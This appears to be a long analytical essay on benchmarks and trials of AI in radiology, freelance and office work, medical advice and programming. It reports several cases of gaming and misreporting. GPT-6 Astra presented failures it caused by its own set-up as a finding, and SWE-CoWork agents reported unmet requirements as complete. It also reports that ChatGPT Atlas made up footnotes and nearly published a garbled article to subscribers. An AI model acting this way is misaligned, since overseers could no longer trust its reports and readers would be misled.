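General-purpose AI models such as GPT-5 can attempt any kind of scan, so researchers have begun testing them as radiologists are tested. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) used 50 difficult cases that were kept private, each with a single image and an unambiguous answer. Four certified radiologists scored 83% on average, and four trainees averaged 45%. The best of five AI models, GPT-5, scored 30%, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1%.

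Two months later, the same group reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Google's new model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 51% on the exam through its web interface and averaged 57% over three runs at a higher reasoning setting, still far below specialists. According to the consultancy OwnYourAI, the same model scored 85.3% on Japan's certifying exam for radiologists, while newly certified radiologists scored from 65% to 83%.

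Clues in the wording of exam questions may explain part of the difference. AuntMinnie's *LLMs perform well on Japanese radiology board exam* describes how researchers gave earlier models 233 questions from this exam with and without the images, to see how much they could answer from the text. Gemini 3 Pro did better with the images than without them, so it was getting some information from the scans. RadLE's cases consist of an image and a standard request for a diagnosis, so their wording contains no such clues.

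The second version of RadLE has 200 cases and also asks for a confidence rating. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* explains that a confident correct answer earns the full ten points, a confident wrong one loses ten, and "I don't know" scores zero, so the maximum is 2,000. A model that always claims certainty and gets 120 cases right would score 400, while one that is certain and right on 100 cases and answers "I don't know" to the rest would score 1,000.

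Radiologists scored 988.7 and the best of 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro was nearly level with the radiologists. It had been at least 26 points behind them on the first version, so much of the change must come from the new cases, readers or instructions rather than from a better model. The Decoder also reports that several models would have ranked much higher if they had declined more cases. Models built for medicine were among the worst in this respect, attempting almost every case and often giving wrong answers with high confidence.

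Newer general models have come out since, and they may already be more accurate than the radiologists on these cases, but that would be weak evidence that they are safe. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), radiologists labelled the answer options to 200 questions by how dangerous each would be, so that the test could measure harm separately from accuracy.

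General models may also have had few scans in their training data. *Hospital-Trained AI Outperforms GPT-5 At Reading Brain Scans* (AZoLifeSciences, 2026) explains that public datasets largely leave out CT and MRI scans because many show identifiable facial features. Training inside a hospital solves that problem, and the resulting model beat GPT-5. But the pneumonia models of 2018 were also trained on hospital archives, so hospital-trained models particularly need testing at other hospitals.

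### Imaging models tested at many sites

The latest specialised models cover far more diseases than CheXNet did and have been more stable at new hospitals. *RADAR*, which the Chinese company Alibaba and its hospital partners published in *Science* in September 2026, describes a model trained on more than 400,000 abdominal CT examinations and their reports. The model looks for 146 findings in 18 parts of the body. Earlier models of this kind tended to rely on shortcuts, so the developers had this one match each organ separately with the part of the report that describes it.

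According to 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), RADAR's average AUC was 0.913 in 39,160 tests at its own institution and about 0.895 at eight outside centres. This drop of about 0.02 is much smaller than the 0.116 that Zech and colleagues measured in Indiana, but the two averages do not cover exactly the same diseases because the outside centres had cases of only 68 to 136 of the 146 findings. On 27,267 emergency scans, RADAR's average AUC was 0.904 for 17 common conditions.

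RADAR also did better than 23 of 26 radiologists on scans from 300 patients. 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026) reports that the three who beat it were all senior, so it outscored all 15 junior radiologists and 8 of the 11 senior ones. The radiologists came from 14 institutions and are a much stronger human baseline than CheXNet's. When they used the model in a test, not during patient care, their sensitivity rose by about 10% and their reading time fell by 31%.

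A model with a high average AUC can still raise false alarms, and the more diseases it checks for, the more it will raise. If a model checks for 146 findings with a specificity of 95% for each, a patient with none of them would get about seven false alarms on average. Even at 99%, the average would be between one and two. A radiologist can take the time to dismiss them, but an autonomous system would need far higher specificity or some way of deciding which findings matter.

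AuntMinnie's *AI model shows promise for reading CT scans like a radiologist would* reports that Merlin, an abdominal CT model from Stanford, also performed consistently on more than 44,000 scans from outside sites. But a July 2026 review found that evidence for such models still comes largely from public benchmarks, stored records and controlled settings, according to AlphaGalileo's *Medical imaging foundation models face the clinical reality test*.

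One of the exceptions is Astra, a model that drafts CT reports and is unrelated to OpenAI's model of the same name. *weight for Astra*, a paper by its developers, reports that junior and mid-level radiologists at outside hospitals drafted chest reports 29.6% faster with the model, and that their abdominal reports were 11.3% more complete, even though the model had not been adjusted for those hospitals. The radiologists remained responsible for the reports, so the result supports assisted use at new hospitals but does not show when the model could be used autonomously.

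## Tests built from paid work

A test can be easier than the work it represents because its makers left out awkward cases, which are missing from many collections of X-rays, for example. Some researchers try to avoid this by starting with jobs that clients paid people to do. They give an AI agent the same instructions and files, and ask whether a client would accept what it delivers. On the best-known test of this kind, the top score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026.

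### The Remote Labor Index

That test is the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety built with the data company Scale AI. The team recruited 358 experienced freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). It then added some projects from other sources and removed unsuitable ones, leaving 240 projects.

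Each project comes with a brief, the input files and the work the freelancer delivered. In one, the freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model and five animations from photographs of earbuds. In another, the client asked for an engagement ring to be redesigned with a different stone, and for realistic images of it in two colours of gold. The projects took a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200, but some long ones raise the averages to 29 hours and $633.

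A human rater compares the agent's files with the freelancer's and decides whether the agent's version satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's does and whether a "reasonable client" would accept it. The team had tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall below professional standards. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In October 2025 the best agent's rate was 2.5%, or six projects.

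Mazeika and colleagues report that raters agreed with each other more than 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliable rating than it seems, because nearly every project failed. Two raters who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree on about 95% of them. At a pass rate of 41%, random raters would agree only about half the time, so measuring agreement again now would be much more informative.

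The projects are real, but they were selected from only part of freelance work. The team excluded jobs that involve physical labour, require talking to people, or take time to show results, such as improving a website's search ranking. It also excluded work that raters could not easily judge in a web browser, such as back-end programming. The 240 projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and lean heavily towards work a rater can see or hear.

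Grading by hand is slow, so the team tried to build an AI judge. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the judge matched the human pass rate on older models, because the team had tuned it to, but passed far too many projects from newer ones. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and had no textures. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software to notice this, and AI agents are still poor at using such software. The AI judge ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it can help track progress even though it overstates the quality of the work.

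### From 2.5% to 41.3% in a year

The scores have risen faster with each round of results:

| Model | Results published | Automation rate | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Mid-2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

The last score comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The model that earned it was well ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which both scored about 21%. With 240 projects, chance alone could move its score by about six points either way, far too little to explain the lead or the rise.

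Some of the rise came from giving agents more time, software and feedback. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that agents in the first evaluations had one hour per project and little relevant software. By mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety was giving them up to 24 hours, over 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised each draft until the work was good enough or the budget ran out. But these changes can't be the main cause. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% after the first improvements, and Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 in the same round of tests, though it had a larger budget.

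The odds of an acceptable result rose from about 1 to 39, at the 2.5% score, to about 1 to 1.4, at 41.3%, an improvement by a factor of 27. Another improvement of the same size would bring the automation rate to 95%, and agents would get there around the end of 2027 if the odds kept growing at this pace. That would be a short lag compared with the one for English-to-German translation, which has lasted seven years so far. Anyone estimating the lag from the 2.5% score alone would probably have guessed many years.

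The projection could easily be too optimistic. Giving agents more time and software helps a lot the first time but less the second. The remaining projects may also differ in kind from those agents have already learned to do. The Center for AI Safety mentions transcribing music and testing a video game by playing it, two tasks that skilled people can do quickly but models could not.

The Center also found that agents' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly on projects that took people longer. METR's time horizons are based on the assumption that longer tasks are harder, which is roughly true in software, but they cannot be used to predict which freelance projects an agent will finish.

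It is also unclear what score would count as mastery. The index compares agents' work with that of the freelancer who originally did the job. A second freelancer given the same brief would sometimes fall short too, so an agent could match a typical freelancer while scoring well below 100%.

An agent can be worth trying long before it reaches that level. Suppose a client tries the agent first and hires a freelancer whenever it fails. If the agent is as likely to succeed on expensive projects as on cheap ones, a success rate of 15.8% saves about $100 per project on average. That is less than the $150 per project that the Center allowed Fable 5 to spend, and the client would still have to inspect the work. At 41.3%, the saving rises to about $260. A client could reasonably have ignored such agents in the summer and started trying them in the autumn, even though they still failed on most projects.

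### GDPval and APEX-Agents

Two other benchmarks also try to measure work of economic value, but professionals wrote their tasks for the purpose of testing. Brand and Burnham, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, compared them with the Remote Labor Index:

| | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Mercor | OpenAI |
| Tasks | 240 | 480 | 1,320 |
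| Kind of work | Mostly design, audio and video | Investment banking, consulting, corporate law | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| Grading | People compare it with a freelancer's work | An AI model applies a checklist | Experts compare it with another expert's work |
| Top score, February 2026 | 4% | 30% | 74% |

In a typical GDPval task, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a quote from a customer's request and a price list. Graders preferred the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro to human experts' work in 60% of comparisons and called 14% ties. By the definition used here, AI had mastered GDPval by February 2026, when the best agent could complete only one in 25 projects on the Remote Labor Index.

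This contrast exists partly because models are generally better at producing text than images and sound. But Brand and Burnham think even high scores on all three benchmarks would not mean AI could take over whole jobs, because the tasks are too self-contained. An agent gets one set of instructions, works alone and hands in one result, whereas people at work ask what the client wants, show drafts and respond to comments. They also have to follow their company's policies and plans, which the benchmarks leave out. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that as scores rise, AI will change jobs much as coding agents changed programming, with workers spending less time doing tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking.

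APEX-Agents has somewhat messier tasks than the other tests. In one legal task, for instance, the agent has to decide whether a data breach involved personal data, and its files include material on an unrelated client and on other countries' privacy laws. APEX-Agents also used language models to make the tasks harder, so its scores may understate how well agents do on ordinary legal or financial work.

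*WorkWorlds* (2026) directly tests how much a tidy environment helps. Its designers built a simulated company before writing any tasks, so the files were not arranged around the work. The paper reports that agents met 76.7% of the grading criteria when experts had selected the materials for each task, and 68.0% when the agents had everything an employee in that role could see. The share of criteria they failed rose by more than a third. This supports the objection about self-contained tasks, but the drop is small compared with the gap between 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index.

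Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) makes a stronger criticism of GDPval, arguing that the benchmark was failing as an early sign of automation because AI had matched the experts but its economic effects were still muted. This conclusion was premature. AI reached parity shortly after GDPval came out, and companies need more than a few months to reorganise their work, even around a tool that works as well as its benchmark score suggests.

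### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

In the same article, the researcher Anson Ho gave AI systems three tasks from the job. Ho intentionally traded some rigour for realism, since the only way to judge the results was by whether they were good enough to use.

The systems failed all three tasks. Claude Code built a copy of an interactive economic model that worked but made many wrong predictions. After about 40 comments, the article Claude Opus 4.5 wrote still had so many small faults that rewriting it from scratch seemed easier. ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, copied an article to the newsletter site Substack but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled version to more than 10,000 subscribers. Ho gave each task a 5% or 10% chance of being something AI could do by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by dates ranging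 from late 2027 to early 2029.

Epoch then turned the exercise into a regular evaluation. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports results from October for five kinds of task, including graphic design and planning research. Epoch graded the output against the same requirements it uses for employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

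Hong and colleagues stress that the models were not 65% of the way to automating the work. Every output would have needed revision or rejection if an employee had submitted it. The requirements the models met may also have been the easier ones. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reader would have to check the set-up to discover that the conclusion was false. Fable 5.1's faults were easier to see. It was given many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart where a human designer had made a simple one.

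*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. In analysing a data centre, however, two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would make them unreliable judges of when a job is finished.

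GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%, yet the two roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The index had been a better guide a month earlier, when GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 tied on Epoch's work and had similar index scores of 166 and 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Two pairs of models are too few to show how often the index is misleading, but an employer who relied on it in November would have had no reason to prefer Fable 5.2.

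Epoch's result that no model passed any task partly reflects how it chooses tasks. Before the October report, it removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch has since automated part of the chart-making in its daily work. If it keeps removing tasks that models can do, the number passed will stay near zero however much work it hands over to them. The scores also come from one small organisation with demanding standards, and another employer might accept work that Epoch would send back.

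### Agents' Last Exam

Grading by hand limits how many tasks a test can have and how often anyone can repeat it. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid these limits in *Agents' Last Exam* by using software to grade real projects. The team, led from the University of California, Berkeley, gathered 1,490 tasks in 55 fields with the help of more than 250 professionals. Most of them contributed projects they had already completed, which could take days or weeks. The software compares the agent's files with the expert's or checks them against fixed criteria.

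Automatic grading limits which tasks a test can include. Sun and colleagues would accept a request to reproduce an existing video game in a particular program, because software can compare the maps and characters with the original. They would reject a request to design a new game with monsters, because it has no checkable answer. This limit excludes much of what freelance clients pay for, as well as the open-ended work on which Epoch found models weakest.

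Agents' Last Exam was still much harder than ordinary benchmarks. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. It completed 26.2% of the exam's tasks and 8.6% of the hardest ones, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7 failed all of the hardest tasks. Spending more did not reliably improve results. One run used $630 of computing and succeeded on only 2.9% of its tasks.

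The current leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, covers 122 public tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 45.9%, followed by Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5, both at 43.4%, and GPT-6 Astra at 42.6%. The sixth-place model scores 41%, only six tasks behind the leader, so replacing a few tasks could change the ranking.

Part of the rise in scores since the summer comes from a change in the test rather than better models. On the archived first version, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, Opus 5.5 scored 38.2% and GPT-6 Astra 34.2%. The same models scored several points higher on the new version. The leaderboard also uses the public tasks. Sun and colleagues kept about 90% of the collection private to limit contamination, and scores on those tasks would be better evidence of what newer models can do.

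The leaderboard also gives partial credit. Gemini 4 Carbon earned 77.4% of the available marks but fully completed fewer than half of the tasks. Epoch's averages of 65% and 82% also reflect partial credit, so they are consistent with the same models completing none of its tasks to an employee's standard.

Critics also disagree with the exam's choice of fields. It follows the US government's list of occupations, and GDPval started from the industries that contribute most to economic output. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) consider this a mistake, because AI's effects are concentrated in a few areas and many tasks are not worth the price of the best models. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields, such as chip design, finance and biology, and leaves out government and real estate. This approach suits an investor tracking the most valuable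 uses, but it is less suitable for measuring how widely AI can do people's jobs, since it skips the fields where progress may matter least to AI companies.

### Agents with simulated colleagues

In all of these tests except Epoch's article-writing task, an agent that misunderstands the job cannot find out before its work is graded, whereas a freelancer would message the client. The tests might therefore seem to understate what an agent could do if it had someone to ask.

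*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tests AI agents on 101 programming assignments. Each starts with a short note, and the agent has to get the rest of the requirements from company records and 26 simulated colleagues. The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests for new behaviour but fully completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. When Xuan gave GPT-6 Astra and another model all the requirements at the start, their pass rate on these tests rose by about 16 percentage points but they completed no more assignments, so missing information was only part of the problem.

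The agents usually asked the right person. Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. When a colleague put off answering, the agents often didn't ask again. Of the requirements they reported as complete, 31% failed the tests, so a manager could not rely on their progress reports.

*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) extends the idea to office work. An agent must work a nine-hour day at a simulated company with 15 colleagues, a handbook and nine business systems. It has routine duties and a project that it can finish only with other people's help, and new requests arrive while it works. A day counts as a success only if the agent meets every obligation and does nothing forbidden.

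Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 69.6% of the 56 days and Gemini 4 Carbon on 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%. With so few days, Fable 5.2's true success rate could be about 12 points higher or lower. If its failures were independent, it would complete a five-day week without a failure about 16% of the time. People also forget things at work, but they can often fix their mistakes the next morning, and a test of single days doesn't allow for that.

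## Randomised trials of people using AI for medical advice and programming

In SWE-CoWork and ORGWorld, software simulates the agent's colleagues, but real people forget to mention things, misread answers and ignore good suggestions. Researchers can measure how much this matters with randomised trials, which assign access to AI at random. In one trial, members of the public who consulted chatbots were no better at judging an illness than people who did not. In another, experienced programmers took longer to do their work when they could use AI. Both trials tested models that are now old, and later studies have found partly different results.

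### What medical exam questions leave out

The usual benchmark of medical knowledge is MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US licensing exam, which has a pass mark of roughly 60%. Models first passed that mark in 2022, and Google researchers reported a score of 67.6% that December. Google's Med-PaLM 2 reached 86.5% in May 2023, close to the 87% usually given for experts, and Microsoft researchers got GPT-4 past 90% that November. OpenAI's o1-preview scored about 96% in late 2024. Scores have also risen on harder tests. *Making Chatbots more human* reports that GPT-5 outscored licensed experts by 24% on reasoning and 29% on comprehension on MedXpertQA-MM, which includes medical images.

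A medical exam question gives the model a complete case, typically the patient's age, the main symptom and when it began, the relevant history and the examination findings, followed by a few possible answers. Whoever wrote it knew the diagnosis and chose the details that lead to it. But a patient might type only that they have had a bad headache since last night, and not think to add that it came on within seconds.

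*Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) argues that whoever writes a case has already done the hard thinking in triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care. Patients leave out symptoms, describe them wrongly or dwell on ones that don't matter. An exam tests whether a model can interpret a history, but not whether it can obtain one. This is a large omission, because *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the history a patient gives in conversation provides the basis for 75% to 80% of diagnoses.

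### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) had ordinary people consult a language model about medical cases. Doctors helped the University of Oxford team write ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed on the brain. In one, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out with friends, and in another, a new mother is constantly breathless and exhausted.

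The team randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or a control group that could use any source, such as a search engine. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what they would do about it, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

The figures for the control group and for the chats come from the German technology site heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*:

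| Who named a condition | Share of cases with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Models, given the whole scenario | 94.9% |
| Models, while chatting with participants | 65% to 73% |
| Participants who used a model | At most 34.5% |
| Control group | 47% |

About 22 to 30 percentage points of the loss came from the models having to work from what participants told them. At least another 30 came from participants leaving a correct condition out of their answer after a model had named it.

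The first loss occurred because participants often didn't know what information a model needed. According to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), about half of the mistakes appeared to come from messages that left out relevant symptoms or gave too little detail. Small differences in wording also changed the answers a great deal. Bean and colleagues give the example of whether a participant wrote that the headache had developed "suddenly". Doctors treat sudden onset as a warning sign of bleeding, but a layperson has no reason to include the word.

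The second loss occurred because the models mixed good suggestions with bad ones. People with medical training could have discarded the bad ones, but they would have needed the chatbot less. The control group's better results are harder to explain. Participants who saw a plausible list from a chatbot may have dropped their own sensible guesses, though the trial was not designed to test this.

The models were much less accurate at choosing what to do next, picking the right course of action in only 56.3% of cases even when tested alone. Participants who used them got it right in at most 44.2%, about the same as the control group. Even perfect communication would therefore have left more than four in ten people with the wrong advice on whether to seek care, and for a patient with a brain haemorrhage, knowing whether to seek care matters more than knowing the name of the condition.

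Exam scores did not predict these results. According to heise, the models did better on MedQA questions than with participants in 26 of 30 comparisons, and models that scored above 80% on the exam questions sometimes scored below 20% with users. The questions test medical knowledge, the one part of the process that already worked well, so measuring it more precisely could not reveal the weak parts.

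Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated patients, which developers increasingly use as a cheap substitute for human testers. The simulations did not predict the failures either. A likely reason is that the language model playing a patient has medical knowledge that the real participants lacked. It tends to mention the relevant details, and it can recognise the right answer among several.

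### Objections to the Oxford result

Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg, told heise that the 94.9% was somewhat misleading because experts had probably written the messages given to the models. Her criticism is a good reason not to treat the figure as a measure of what a chatbot could do for an ordinary user. But it applies equally to exam scores, which also depend on experts' descriptions, so it supports the trial's main conclusion.

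The participants were not ill and worked from a written description, which gave them the facts, whereas a patient has to notice the symptoms first. But a patient can answer a follow-up question about how the pain feels and has a strong reason to keep asking. Real patients might therefore do better or worse than the participants did.

The most obvious objection to the trial is that its models are old. OpenAI told The Star that the model in the trial was no longer in use, and that current ones were significantly better at health questions and made far fewer errors in potentially urgent situations. This is very likely true, but much of the failure came from what people typed and how they interpreted the replies, rather than from the quality of the answers.

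### Newer models and real symptoms

Much of the research on newer models has again tested them without human users. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for consumers, rated 51.6% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. The researchers instructed it to choose one of four lettered options, use only the information in the message and ask no clarifying questions.

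Fraile Navarro and colleagues suspected that these restrictions had produced many of the errors. They gave 17 scenarios to five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, once in exam form and once as a message a patient might type. The share of correct answers rose from 63.6% in exam form to 70.1% with the patient-style messages. For an asthma attack, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter, but in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from none to all 25, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

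This is good evidence against reading 51.6% as the rate at which ChatGPT Health fails its users, but it does not show that such services are safe. With patient-style messages, the models still misjudged the urgency in three out of ten cases. When the group used Ramaswamy's original prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the asthma emergency in only 7 of 16 versions. Language models also wrote the scenarios and interpreted the free-text answers. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* separately compared three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three models underrated some urgent cases and made major safety errors.

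Breda and colleagues studied people with symptoms of their own. Google randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five chatbots built on its Gemini model. One let the user lead the conversation, as consumer chatbots normally do. The other four questioned the user, some from a standard list of medical questions and some with questions the model chose. When users reported a doctor's diagnosis, the questioning chatbots had included it in their top five suggestions in roughly three quarters of cases, and were 27.6% more accurate on average than the user-led one. Whether the questions came from the standard list or the model made no significant difference.

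So a chatbot that interviews people can recover much of what they leave out, which was the first of the two losses in the Oxford study. Google's study gives little evidence about the second, because a list of five that contains the right diagnosis also contains four wrong ones, and Google did not measure what users decided to do. The study also had no group without AI. Doctors who read the same conversations produced less accurate lists, but they could not ask their own questions. Only 9% of users reported a diagnosis, and some had lived with their illness for years and may have described it in a doctor's terms.

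*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE system with 100 patients at a Boston clinic, who talked to it in the days before an urgent-care appointment. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis, taken from medical records eight weeks later, in 90% of cases, and its top three included it in 75%. Evaluators who did not know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and the safety of its treatment plans about as highly as those of the clinic's staff, though the staff's plans were more practical and cost-effective.

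These results are far better than Oxford's, but AMIE was tested with many more safeguards. A physician watched every chat, ready to stop it, and corrected any errors with the patient afterwards. The patients then saw a clinician. The clinic excluded emergencies, mental health problems, known pregnancies and people who had only a phone to chat on. No chat had to be stopped, but with 100 patients the true rate of dangerous chats could still be as high as 3%. The study had no control group and is best read as early evidence for assisted use.

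### Clinicians with an AI assistant

Clinicians do not always benefit from AI suggestions, though they should be better than laypeople at judging them. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, US physicians working through written cases scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored about 92%. A later trial by the same group, on treatment decisions, found a gain of 6.5 points.

The largest studies in live care come from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year of practice. Penda's AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to review the notes as an officer writes them. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow one for a moderate concern and a red one for a serious one. The officer must acknowledge a red mark but may overrule it.

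*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinical officers with and without an AI decision-support tool. Physicians reviewed a sample of the records without knowing which officers had the tool, and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

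The tool had this effect only after Penda made it respond faster and began coaching officers who left red alerts unresolved, changes that would not have affected a model's benchmark score. In the first month, before those changes, the reductions were 6% and 4%, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

The reviewing physicians saw only written records, so the tool could have reduced apparent errors by prompting officers to write more down, without changing patients' care. The largest reduction, 32%, was in history-taking errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

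Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether patients benefited from the AI tool in a trial at Penda with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate slightly favoured the tool, with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

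The records were again better with AI. This did not show up in patients' health, partly because most people who visit such a clinic recover whatever the officer does. If 2% of treatments fail, a tool that prevents a tenth of the failures helps only two patients in every 1,000. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital stays could take more than 100,000 patients. Penda's standards were also unusually high to begin with, so a weaker clinic might gain more.

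Agweyu and colleagues found no sign that the tool harmed anyone. But they set no limit in advance on how large a shortfall they would accept, so the trial does not establish that care with the tool was as safe as care without it. The Microsoft team that claimed parity in translation also set no such limit.

Another reason for the small effect was that officers often didn't follow the advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% of them safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers fully followed 20%, partly followed 57% and ignored 23%. The panel considered their response unjustified in 72% of cases. Much as in Oxford, correct advice was on the screen and the person reading it did not fully use it. (People can also err in the other direction, as radiologists do when they defer to faulty software.)

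### METR's trial of experienced programmers

Programmers can test an AI system's output, so they should find it easier than patients to use what is good and reject the rest. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) examined this for METR with 16 developers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. METR paid the developers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years.

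Each developer listed real issues they wanted to resolve and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each issue. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because the developers had defined the tasks beforehand, AI could not improve the result by splitting work into more pieces or producing longer code. Earlier field studies found gains of 14% to 51%, but they counted lines of code, changes or pull requests, so either effect could have inflated their results.

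Over 246 issues, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted even larger time savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. The developers also knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to add. Becker and colleagues note that the result is compatible with AI greatly speeding up work on new projects or unfamiliar code.

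Domenic Denicola, who took part in the trial, maintains a project of about a million lines that imitates part of a web browser. The AI repeatedly failed to follow the conventions of neighbouring files, so Denicola had to check every test it wrote. In one exchange, Gemini kept trying to add a constant that is not in the web's official specification, apparently because older rules had similar ones. Denicola found repetitive tasks more engaging with AI, because getting the agent to do everything was a kind of game, but did not think they went faster. This engagement may partly explain why developers misjudged how long their work took.

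In METR's early trials on some of the same projects, agents working alone could often write the core of a solution but left out documentation or tests, or didn't follow the required style. For a developer who already knew how to solve the problem, finishing the agent's work could take longer than writing the whole solution themselves.

### The follow-up and the developers who declined

In August 2025 METR began a second trial, using newer AI tools, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI than without it (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include a possible slowdown, and METR considers the data unreliable.

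The main problem was that developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would have been barred from using it on a randomly chosen half of their tasks. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made these problems worse.

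Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the other five. The true saving is 25%, but if the developer holds back the five tasks on which AI helps, the trial will measure no saving. METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit. Measuring time had also become harder, because some developers ran several agents at once and did other work while they waited.

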